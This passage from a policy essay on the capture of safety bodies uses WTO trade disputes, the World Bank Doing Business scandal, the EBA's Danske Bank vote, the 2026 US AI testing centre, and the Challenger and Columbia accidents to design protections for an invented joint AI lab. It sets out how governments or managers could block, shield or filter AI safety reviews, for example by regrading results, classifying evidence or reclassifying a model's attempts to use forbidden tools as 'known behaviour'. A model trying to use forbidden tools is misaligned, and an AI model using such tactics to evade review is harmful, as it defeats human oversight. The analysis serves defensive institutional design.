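Kawase was urging Japan to file a complaint, and no panel has tested his argument. Japan also had reason to hesitate, because in 2019 the Appellate Body had reversed a panel ruling in its favor on South Korea's earlier restrictions on Japanese seafood. South Korea's stated level of protection combined a numerical limit on radiation with a broader aim of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable, and the Appellate Body faulted the panel for concentrating on the number. A partly qualitative standard is harder to enforce against the government that set it.

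China then relaxed the ban in stages. In September 2024 the two governments agreed that China would gradually restore imports once other countries had taken part in monitoring the water. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from all but ten Japanese prefectures, provided that Japanese processing plants registered again. Japan applied to register about 700 plants. Its trade ministry, METI (2026), reports that only three had completed the process by the end of March 2026, and that China had approved none since July 2025.

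The political quarrel came in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke in parliament about a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. China told Japan through diplomatic channels that it would stop accepting registration applications (Jiji Press, *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again*, 2025). It gave Japan as its reason that the water needed more monitoring (The Jakarta Post, *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute*, 2025). In public, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman complained that Japan had not supplied promised technical documents and also criticised Takaichi's remarks (Zhao, *China notifies Japan of import ban on aquatic products*, 2025). A day later, a journalist asked China's commerce ministry to confirm the suspension. The spokesperson had no information to share about seafood and turned to the remarks on Taiwan instead (ministry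 transcript, MOFCOM, 2025).

A panel could reasonably treat the timing and the mixture of reasons as warning signals, like the unexplained reversal in the salmon case. But the new approvals had stopped in July, months before Takaichi's remarks, so the quarrel cannot explain the whole delay. China may have had real complaints about Japan's paperwork, or other political reasons for going slowly.

The dispute remains unresolved. In June 2026 METI was still pressing China to register more plants and only considering a WTO complaint. It also listed a complete ban by Russia and narrower restrictions in Hong Kong and Macao. Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) reports that the head of Japan's fisheries federation said in August that some countries and regions still restricted Japanese seafood. Takaichi shook hands with President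 Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen in November but left China without formal talks, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*.

### Enforcement without an appeal court

Even a clear victory for Japan might once have taken years to enforce, and enforcement has since become harder. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, leaving it with too few judges to hear new cases from December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now leave the case open indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void". METI lists two of Japan's complaints against India, over tariffs on technology goods and duties on steel, as pending at the Appellate Body.

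China and Japan can avoid this because both belong to an interim arrangement that the EU, China and others set up in 2020. Its members send appeals to arbitration. Kawase credits it with helping to settle an earlier dispute over Chinese duties on Japanese stainless steel without an appeal. South Korea and India had not joined when he wrote, so the arrangement would not have helped Japan against either of them.

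Most disputes end well before this stage. Kawase counts more than 600 WTO cases, most of which governments resolved before a panel issued its report. Governments can also question one another's food and health measures in a WTO committee, where they learn who else objects and whether a formal case is worth bringing. The committee took up a record 76 such concerns in March 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review record SPS trade concerns; group weighs transparency challenges, solutions* (2026). A rising count could mean that governments are disguising more protectionism as safety rules, or that they find the committee more useful.

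If every member of a joint lab has to consent to each appointment to its appeals panel, one government can shut the panel down by refusing every candidate. Letting judges stay in office until they are replaced would remove most of that power.

### Do the tests punish honest caution?

Critics say trade judges should not review science. They argue that precaution is most valuable while the evidence is still thin, and that a rule requiring an estimate of likelihood penalises governments for acting early. Australia told the Appellate Body that the panel had diminished its right to take a cautious approach. The critics' best example is the hormones case, which Europe lost even though it restricted its own farmers as well as foreign ones and the judges found no disguised protection.

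Defenders answer that the tests leave much room for caution. The WTO judges in the salmon case said that a government may aim for zero risk and describe likelihood in words, and that the risk need not reach any particular size. In the 2008 hormones ruling, the Appellate Body went further and told panels to ask whether respectable science and coherent reasoning support a risk assessment, not to decide whether it is correct. Where there is too little evidence for such an assessment, a government can use Article 5.7.

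This is a good defence of the consistency test, because a sincerely cautious government can pass it by being equally cautious with everyone. It is less persuasive for the risk assessment, because a government may act in good faith and still lack the studies it needs. An AI lab would constantly face that lack of studies, so its founders should be slower than the judges in the salmon case to infer bad faith from a weak assessment.

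But doing without assessments would go too far. Ishikawa, another scholar, had argued that almost any assessment of radioactive substances would pass, because they carry some cancer risk at any dose. Kawase replied that the degree of risk matters. Treated water is far less dangerous than the "Demon Core", a lump of plutonium that killed two physicists at Los Alamos in the 1940s, so the fact that both are radioactive does not justify the same response. Ishikawa's argument could apply to any advanced AI model, since nobody can completely rule out catastrophe. If that were enough, every objection would succeed and reviewers could not tell serious objections from excuses.

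### The tests inside a lab

Suppose that each member of the invented lab appoints one reviewer to the seven-seat safety panel, where approval takes five votes. Researchers from member C propose a large training run, and the resulting model would compete with those of a national AI company in member B. The reviewers from E and F have sincere doubts about the run. B's reviewer casts the third vote against it, which blocks it, saying that the model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. In the spring, the same reviewer had voted for a run led by B. On a standard test, a small pilot version of B's model raised amateurs' success rate by 12 percentage points, compared with 9 for the pilot version of C's model.

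B's reviewer would easily pass the test of scientific basis, because the pilot result is evidence of a real hazard. In a young science, most objections will have some evidence behind them, so the test will catch only the most obvious obstruction.

The risk assessment would require more of B's reviewer, who would have to name the harm, estimate its likelihood at least in words, and say how each condition the panel could impose would change that likelihood. Writing that the danger "cannot be excluded" would not be enough. But the lab should not copy the WTO's burden of proof. In a trade dispute, the complaining government has to make a case against the ban. In the lab, C has to show that its run is safe, and requiring B to prove the danger first would make unjustified approvals easier. B's reviewer should have to give reasons rather than proof, by identifying the step in C's safety case that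 fails and the evidence that would repair it.

B's case is weakest on consistency. Both runs involve the same hazard, so they can be compared, and B's reviewer accepted the larger effect from B's own project. There may be a good explanation. C's full model might be much bigger, or research since the spring might have made the same score more worrying. Without a good explanation, other warning signs would matter, such as an early note in which the reviewer recommended approving C's run with conditions. If B lets its national company train similar models at home with few safeguards, that would count slightly against B, as Australia's apparent lack of internal controls did against Australia.

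Showing that the panel treated B and C inconsistently would not show that C's run is safe. Perhaps the panel should have refused both. After Australia lost the dispute over salmon, it responded partly by tightening its rules for other fish. Similarly, the right response here might be to reopen the approval of B's run.

The panel would also ask whether something short of refusal would be enough. It might approve C's run if the team removed certain biology papers from the training data and kept the finished model off the internet. This test should work better in a lab than in trade, because a lab's charter can set one risk threshold for every project, whereas under WTO rules each country picks its own level of protection and B could claim to want almost no risk. The charter's threshold has to be fairly precise, or B could rely on the vaguer part of the standard, as South Korea did.

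B's reviewer could say instead that the evidence is too thin to judge. Japan failed with that argument because scientists had studied fire blight for so long, but it would often be true of AI. The limit on B would then have to come from the other half of Article 5.7. The reviewer would name a test that could settle the doubt, and the panel would vote again on a fixed date, perhaps 30 days later. C would still have to make its safety case at that vote, because automatic approval at the deadline would reward C for waiting.

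An appeals panel could use those answers to decide whether B had discriminated against C or disguised a commercial restriction as a safety finding. It would not need to know what B's ministers had said in private.

All this would be useless if a case took years. Canada could still sell salmon in 2000, but a training run delayed by four and a half years would be obsolete, and a six-week delay might be enough for B. WTO rulings generally require a government to change its measure but not to compensate anyone for past losses, so a government that expects to lose can still gain while the case runs. Retaliation may not deter a rich member either, as the hormones dispute showed. A lab would need a ruling within days, from people appointed by neither B nor C.

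B might also block C's project without formally refusing it. Chinese officials kept out fish from 700 Japanese plants by leaving their applications unanswered. Since C's project cannot start without approval, a reviewer can stop it without voting by repeatedly asking for more documents. The lab could set a deadline for each review and give a late reviewer's vote on that project to a substitute, which would end the delay without approving anything by default.

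The shortage of comparable cases is harder to fix. Canada could choose among several kinds of fish, but a lab might carry out only a few large runs a year, each bigger than the last, and B could nearly always point to some difference between two of them. Detecting national voting statistically would take even more decisions. Reviewers could partly remedy this by judging invented or past cases, with country names removed, before they know which projects their governments will care about. B's reviewer would then have to explain any departure from her earlier answers, although she could still argue that the real case was different.

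## How can a government shield its own projects from a safety body?

Protecting its own project is harder for a government than holding up a rival's. It can hold up a rival's project with one refusal or an unanswered letter, but its own can't proceed until the safety authority approves it. If each member of the invented lab appoints one reviewer, member A can rely on only one of the five votes it needs. It must win over several other reviewers, change what they see, or get someone else to make the decision.

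### Five levers

The most visible way for a government to shield its project is to use its votes on the lab's governing council. The council sets the budget and can amend the charter, so a government that loses in the safety panel can try again in the council. A and B, with 60 per cent of the shares, might raise the risk threshold just far enough for A's project to pass. The looser threshold would apply to every later project too, but the other members could at least see what had happened.

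A government can also shield its projects less openly, through the threat of withholding funding. Suppose the safety authority costs €50 million a year and members pay in proportion to their shares, with A paying €20 million. If A stopped paying, the other six would have to raise their combined contributions by two-thirds, from €30 million to €50 million, to keep the same staff. A could use this threat in budget talks without mentioning any particular project. Members could weaken the threat by paying several years in advance, though it would return at each renewal.

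Governments also lend staff to the authority. A civil servant on loan may warn her ministry about a bad test result weeks before the panel meets, which gives the ministry time to lobby. Her government can also recall her. If member state A supplies 12 of the authority's 30 testers and recalls them before a review, the other 18 must take longer or run fewer tests. A delay would hurt A's own project, so the recall helps A only if the panel accepts fewer tests.

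The host country controls visas, electricity and the police, and its courts can give orders to whoever runs the data centre. It could refuse entry to an inconvenient reviewer, or use a national-security law to move a project into a building that the authority may not enter. A treaty can forbid both, but the other members would have to enforce it against the government that controls access to the site.

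Finally, a government can classify a test result, which restricts it to people with a security clearance. This is often justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers. But classification also hides the result from other members. If only the reviewers from A, B and C have clearance, approval needs at least two votes from people who have not read the evidence. Those reviewers would be trusting their colleagues, and their votes would be captured assent even if nobody had threatened them. Because the builders bear the burden of proof, the lab could treat any evidence as missing until all seven reviewers have read it.

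### China's ranking at the World Bank

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. After staff reported data irregularities in June 2020, the Bank paused the report, began a series of reviews and hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm's *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed events from 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

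In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. New contributions would change each country's ownership share, and China was among the countries worried about how the Bank would recalculate the shares. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, told the investigators that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if the campaign missed its goals.

China had ranked 78th in the previous edition. From May 2017 senior Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and to others that the ranking did not reflect their country's reforms. Kim gave them what he called his usual answer, that the method might need updating but they should concentrate on reform. The contacts intensified in the weeks before publication. In September China's representative on the Bank's board told regional staff that everyone would be relieved if the ranking improved.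 A month later another official told Georgieva over dinner that she was responsible for making sure the report acknowledged China's reforms.

The analysts' final version moved China down to 85th. China's score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. One of the report's managers sent this version to the printer on 16 October. The next day Kim's aides met the managers and asked how to raise China's ranking. The managers replied that the data were accurate. The aides still told them to calculate how adding Hong Kong's figures to China's would change its rank. The addition would have lifted China to 70th.

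According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva took over on 18 October. She ruled out using Hong Kong's data, for political reasons, and asked for a simulation that used the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of their weighted average. That approach failed because it would have raised other countries too. The senior director of the Bank's research department then recommended publishing the real figures with an explanation. Instead, Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva and a co-founder of *Doing Business*, worked with the managers to find individual figures they could change.

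The managers reopened the data and altered three figures, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point and the country returned to 78th. The managers had looked for figures that someone could reasonably question and that would least affect other countries' scores. One depended on a Chinese law about secured loans, whose effect experts already disputed. Because the law was unique to China, scoring it more generously did not change any other country's score.

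The report came out on 31 October. The senior director had said he could "live with" the solution. He recalled Georgieva thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations.

Georgieva, who was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the investigation appeared, said in a statement quoted in Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal* that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF's board examined the matter and reaffirmed its confidence in her in October 2021. She had told the investigators that she did not ask Djankov to get involved, and he denied revising the report. The investigators believed the managers instead, partly because of emails and because door records placed Djankov in the Bank's offices. They found no proof that Kim had ordered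 improper changes. Kim suggested that his staff might have mistaken his wish to know the ranking for a wish to improve it.

The documents firmly establish the order of events. The evidence about motives is weaker because it rests partly on inference and on statements by managers who had reason to blame their superiors. Machen and colleagues also stated that their findings did not imply misconduct by Chinese officials, whose interest in the ranking they considered legitimate.

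If that is right, a government can benefit from a corrupted finding without doing anything improper. The Chinese officials in this account complained to the president, the chief executive and regional staff, and the Bank's leaders had their own reason to keep China content. A rule barring governments from contacting the analysts would have changed little. In the invented lab, A could complain to the director about a review while the members were negotiating the next five-year budget. The director could then ask the reviewers to look again without mentioning A. The reviewers would see this as pressure from management, although it began with a member state.

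A very small change to the results may be enough. Suppose 23 of 200 amateurs complete a dangerous task with a model's help, a rate of 11.5 per cent, when the lab's limit is 10 per cent. If the graders change four borderline successes to failures, the rate falls to 9.5 per cent and the model passes. Each new grade might be defensible, but it is a warning sign that the graders reopened one project's results after learning that it had failed. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the previous edition of *Doing Business*, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already worried about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. The investigators suggested remedies that would also suit a lab: keeping results inside the team until they were final, commissioning routine outside audits, and letting external researchers check the data after publication.

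### Saudi Arabia and Jordan

Saudi officials had complained in 2018 that the Bank failed to recognise many of their reforms. In August 2019, a draft list of the most improved countries for the 2020 edition of *Doing Business* put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the research department, sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, and the employee confirmed them. He then had the team look for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's score instead. The team added a point for the treatment of debts and reduced the estimated time to comply with a new sales tax, and Saudi Arabia moved ahead of Jordan.

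Machen and colleagues concluded that a senior staff member had probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including its large contracts for paid advice. Some of that advice concerned the subjects that *Doing Business* measured, and Djankov had publicly predicted that it would improve Saudi Arabia's results. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or any board member took part, and they did not report that Saudi officials had asked for the changes. Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department. Both denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place.

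A government that is a valuable customer may therefore get lenient treatment without asking for it. A lab's safety authority would have the same conflict of interest if it earned fees by testing the national AI projects of the lab's member states and then reviewed those states' work inside the lab.

### Why the analysts went along

Members of the *Doing Business* team told the investigators that they had nowhere to turn. In 2017 junior staff heard that the instructions came from the very top of the Bank, and they believed they would lose their jobs if they refused. The investigators found that during work on the 2020 edition, Djankov told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Full-time employees described demotions and lost promotions, which they attributed to resisting him. The team took its concerns to the department's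 managers only after he had left, and some people were still afraid more than a year later.

Consultants on short contracts felt most exposed, because some of them could lose the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. The US government had not threatened anyone, but its immigration law made any threat of dismissal by a manager more serious. A lab that hires researchers from seven countries would have many employees in this position, so its founders have a reason to secure residence rights that outlast a contract.

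The team also had few written rules to appeal to. Djankov withheld credit from Azerbaijan for three reforms because he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data, although the team's audit had confirmed most of the country's reforms. He cited an unwritten precedent involving Uzbekistan, and the investigators considered some of his changes plausibly justifiable. Without a written procedure, an analyst who objected would have been disputing a superior's judgement rather than reporting a broken rule.

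The World Bank cancelled *Doing Business* on the day it released the investigation, according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021). The world can manage without a ranking of business rules, but a lab could not so easily close its safety authority and keep training models.

### A board that judged its own members

The World Bank's analysts were employees under pressure from their superiors, whereas at the European Banking Authority (EBA), an agency of the European Union (EU), national officials held the votes themselves. The EBA's main decision-making body, its Board of Supervisors, consists mostly of the heads of national banking supervisors. EU law requires these officials to act in the interest of the whole EU.

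In February 2019 the EBA opened an investigation into whether two of those supervisors, the Danish and Estonian authorities, had broken EU law in supervising the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. The branch had handled about €200 billion of payments, many of them suspicious, between 2007 and 2015. A panel of the EBA's chair and six other board members relied on the staff's analysis and drafted a finding that the authorities had broken EU law under three directives. On 16 April the full board rejected the proposal, as the EBA (2019) announced the next day.

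The voting record became public two years later. Both authorities under investigation had taken part and voted to reject the finding, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal*. Excluding them would not have changed the result, because only one member state supported the panel, as Giegold, then a member of the European Parliament, reported. So at most one of the national supervisors on the panel can have voted for the panel's proposed finding in the full board.

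The board gave legal reasons. It accepted that, in hindsight, the two supervisors had failed in some respects, but many members thought the relevant duties were too unclear to support a finding that anyone had broken them. Agence Europe reported that some doubted whether such a finding was possible for events that predated the EU's newer money-laundering rules. In its *Comment EBA investigation*, the Danish FSA (2019), one of the two supervisors, replied to press criticism by pointing out that the decision belonged to the board. Its director general called the events in Estonia very grave but said this procedure had been the wrong instrument for judging them.

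These arguments may have been correct, and one vote cannot prove capture. But every supervisor on the board had an interest in reading the law narrowly, because a finding against Denmark would have set a standard for judging the others. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, called the outcome disappointing, and City A.M.'s *EU needs to overhaul money laundering safeguards, top official says* reports his call for reform.

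Later in 2019 the EU concentrated the anti-money-laundering work of its three financial agencies in the EBA. In 2024 it created a separate Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which is due to start supervising some of the riskiest financial firms directly in 2028. National supervisors still sit on the new authority's general board, but its executive board consists of a chair and five full-time members who do not run national agencies, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. The authority has yet to supervise a bank directly, so its independence is untested.

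A joint lab that let its council decide whether member state A had broken the safety rules would repeat the EBA's problem on a smaller scale. Even if A were excluded from the decision, each of the other six members might need A's leniency next year.

### The US testing centre in 2026

The US AI testing centre is a national body, owned and directed by one government. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests models that companies submit voluntarily, but it cannot stop a release.

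CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he took charge, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

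The executive order gave the job of building a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities to three other bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, described these provisions in a letter to two White House officials and asked them to let the centre keep publishing where possible.

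The pause was partial. In July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. It also worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models, which the assessment did not name, reached 28.5.

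A government that wanted to shield its own companies would publish tests of foreign models and withhold tests of domestic ones. This pattern would be a warning sign under the consistency test from trade law, but it also has an innocent explanation. Kimi K3's developer was about to release the model for anyone to download, so outsiders could soon repeat the tests, whereas a report on an unreleased US model might describe abilities that no attacker yet had. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. A government that only wanted to help US companies would have kept publishing those findings.

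The White House also kept its rules for testing secret. It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give a non-profit key documents about the framework that the group had sued for, despite an earlier agreement (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

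The reporting line changed in the autumn. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan for three senior officials to move from the centre and report to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. According to the full story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but said the president had set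 up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks.

Nobody quoted in these accounts says that an official altered a test result, though the critics in the Associated Press story fear it could happen. The story's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad, given the July assessments and the draft guidance on testing methods in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But the public has lost a regular account of how named US models perform. An informal reporting line makes that loss more serious, because officials can receive instructions that nobody writes down.

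### The case for government direction

Many people would see nothing wrong with a president directing a federal agency. On this view, some of what looks like shielding is ordinary democratic control, because voters can remove a government but not a panel of experts, and officials who are responsible for a country's security should not have to leave decisions about secret weapons research to scientists.

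Closeness to power can also make a safety body more effective, because even an independent tester doesn't improve safety if nobody consults it. Some people told the Associated Press that moving the US centre nearer the president might bring it more attention and money. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to ABC News. Transformer also counts a loan and puts the centre's total this year at about $15 million. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and Transformer finds the institute more influential than the US centre. The US centre appears to have tested at least one of the two Anthropic models that the US government blocked, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

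This is a good argument for letting governments decide how much risk to accept, what to test and how much to spend, but not for letting them edit or hide the test results. Voters can judge a government's decision to release a risky model only if they can learn that the model was risky. A government that conceals this escapes the accountability that was supposed to justify its control. Members of both main parties have pressed the administration on this point. Budd asked it to let the centre publish its research, and Khanna asked why it had reportedly blocked the centre's assessments.

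The democratic argument is weaker still in a joint lab. A's voters can punish A's government, but the people of B to G cannot, although they would share the danger from a model that A had shielded. The member governments could fairly claim a right to direct the safety authority together, but not individually.

Elected politicians can direct a safety body through general laws passed in public, without controlling individual cases. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would write the US centre's duties into law and authorise $20 million for it. Transformer argues that a legal basis would help protect the centre from political influence.

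A lab's charter could do the same. It could also let the council overrule the safety panel by a recorded vote, provided the lab gave every member the panel's original, unaltered finding. A might still get its project approved that way, but it would first have to persuade other governments to vote for it on the record.

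## How does management win over the body that checks it?

A lab's managers have no vote on the safety panel, but they can often still get its approval. A reviewer who shares their goals may interpret doubtful evidence too favorably. If managers control the information she receives, she may judge fairly but see only some of the facts. When the schedule is tight, she may have the facts and still approve despite serious doubts, because she has no time to resolve them.

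The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Independent test data would help a reviewer from whom management has withheld information, but it would do little for one who already has the data and is afraid to delay a launch.

The best evidence comes from NASA, the US space agency, because public inquiries into two fatal accidents questioned its managers and engineers in detail about what they had known. The comparison with a joint lab is imperfect because NASA's space shuttle programme had no separate safety panel with a veto, and the managers who approved launches were also responsible for the schedule. We can therefore learn more from the accidents about how objections weaken inside an organisation than about how a formal veto fails.

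### The night before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. From December 1982 NASA listed the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On 27 January 1986 managers postponed that day's launch of the shuttle Challenger to the next morning because of crosswinds. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall well below freezing overnight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C).

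The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening from testimony. At about 8:45 p.m. the engineers began presenting their data by telephone to NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold, stiff O-rings would take longer to seal the joint. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had blown past the first seal than on any other flight. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

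The NASA managers did not like Thiokol's recommendation. Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also escaped on a launch at 75°F (24°C). When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get better data since October. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He said the shuttle might have to wait until April under such a rule.

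Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer and muted the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly showed photographs of the sooty joints and his colleague Arnold Thompson drew a sketch, but each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading the managers. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

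Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. For years, Marshall's managers had made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and the engineers could not do it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have met this standard. Five of the joints held even in the accident, so a proof that cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

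A similar reversal in an AI lab would let management benefit from short deadlines. Suppose the charter requires that a model take unauthorised actions in fewer than one task in 1,000. If management has to demonstrate this, it needs about 3,000 test tasks with no unauthorised actions to be 95 per cent confident. If the timetable allows only 500 tests, management cannot complete the safety case and must delay the release.

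Management gains from cutting the tests only if the burden of proof has shifted, so that the reviewers have to prove the model is unsafe. If the model's true failure rate is one in 500, twice the limit, the full 3,000 tests would almost certainly expose the problem, but 500 tests would miss it 37 per cent of the time.

Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had put on Thiokol. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said the NASA managers' remarks made little difference to him. Boisjoly felt that his managers were under a lot of pressure, and in *Ethical Decisions* he later called their private discussion an unethical way to decide. All three were speaking after the disaster and had reputations to defend. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".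 If that is right, NASA had captured Thiokol's approval.

### What the senior managers heard

Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Early on the evening before the launch, Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m., but they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas and did not mention the O-rings. No written launch rule covered the joint's temperature, so Mulloy thought the joint was a matter for his own level of management and that they had resolved it.

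The argument over whether to launch had lasted more than two hours. At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas saw a fax saying so, signed by a Thiokol manager. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch.

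Much of the filtering was routine and had begun long before that night. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, NASA formally restricted further launches until the problem was resolved, but Mulloy waived the restriction six times in a row without Aldrich knowing. A 1983 rule change had ended the duty to report many safety problems to Aldrich's office. The booster managers did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to him. An AI lab's management could control what the safety panel hears in the same way. If the research team classes a model's attempts to use forbidden tools as "known behaviour" rather than incidents, the panel may never learn that the attempts are becoming more frequent.

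NASA had safety staff, but they played no part in the decision. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite any of them to the teleconference, and that none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on the reliability and quality of the shuttle, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability worked for the director who oversaw hardware development.

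Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had O-ring damage in these joints, but more than half of the next sixteen did. A properly staffed safety office might have noticed this trend. Marshall's head of reliability said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles it. The commission thought an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. This is plausible, but it depends on safety officers having better information than everyone else, and five weeks after the accident the problem-reporting system still wrongly listed the joint as having a backup.

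Tight schedules had also weakened NASA's checks without anyone pressuring a reviewer. NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, but the Presidential Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had strained the agency's resources and that NASA was unlikely to manage the 15 scheduled for 1986. Some contract staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious incident minutes before a planned lift-off on 6 January 1986. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the flight rate rose. The commission also blamed NASA's "can-do" attitude, which had helped put people on the moon but made it hard for the agency to turn down a challenge. Safety staff who share that attitude may work longer hours when they should ask for a delay.

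### Columbia and the space station deadline

NASA's original design rules forbade the space shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris, because the shuttle's heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. But the tank's insulating foam still came off, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles after the first flight in 1981, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). As one damaged shuttle after another landed safely, engineers and managers came to treat foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job between flights.

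Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. Until 2002, whenever NASA noticed a loss from this ramp, it recorded an in-flight anomaly, which meant someone had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. But staff sometimes closed the record without dealing with the cause. After a loss in 1983, for instance, they repaired the tiles and declared the matter resolved.

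In October 2002 another piece broke off, about 30 centimetres long, and dented one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording it as an anomaly, as usual, but this time the managers refused. They asked the tank's project office to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline slipped until after the planned return of the following mission, flown by the shuttle Columbia. By that point, the ramp had lost foam on six of the 71 flights with good enough images, although NASA had overlooked two of the six. At that rate, the ramp had about a one in six chance of losing foam again during the two flights NASA chose to make before getting the answer.

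The board concluded that a launch deadline had encouraged managers to keep flying. NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and several shuttle flights had to come first.

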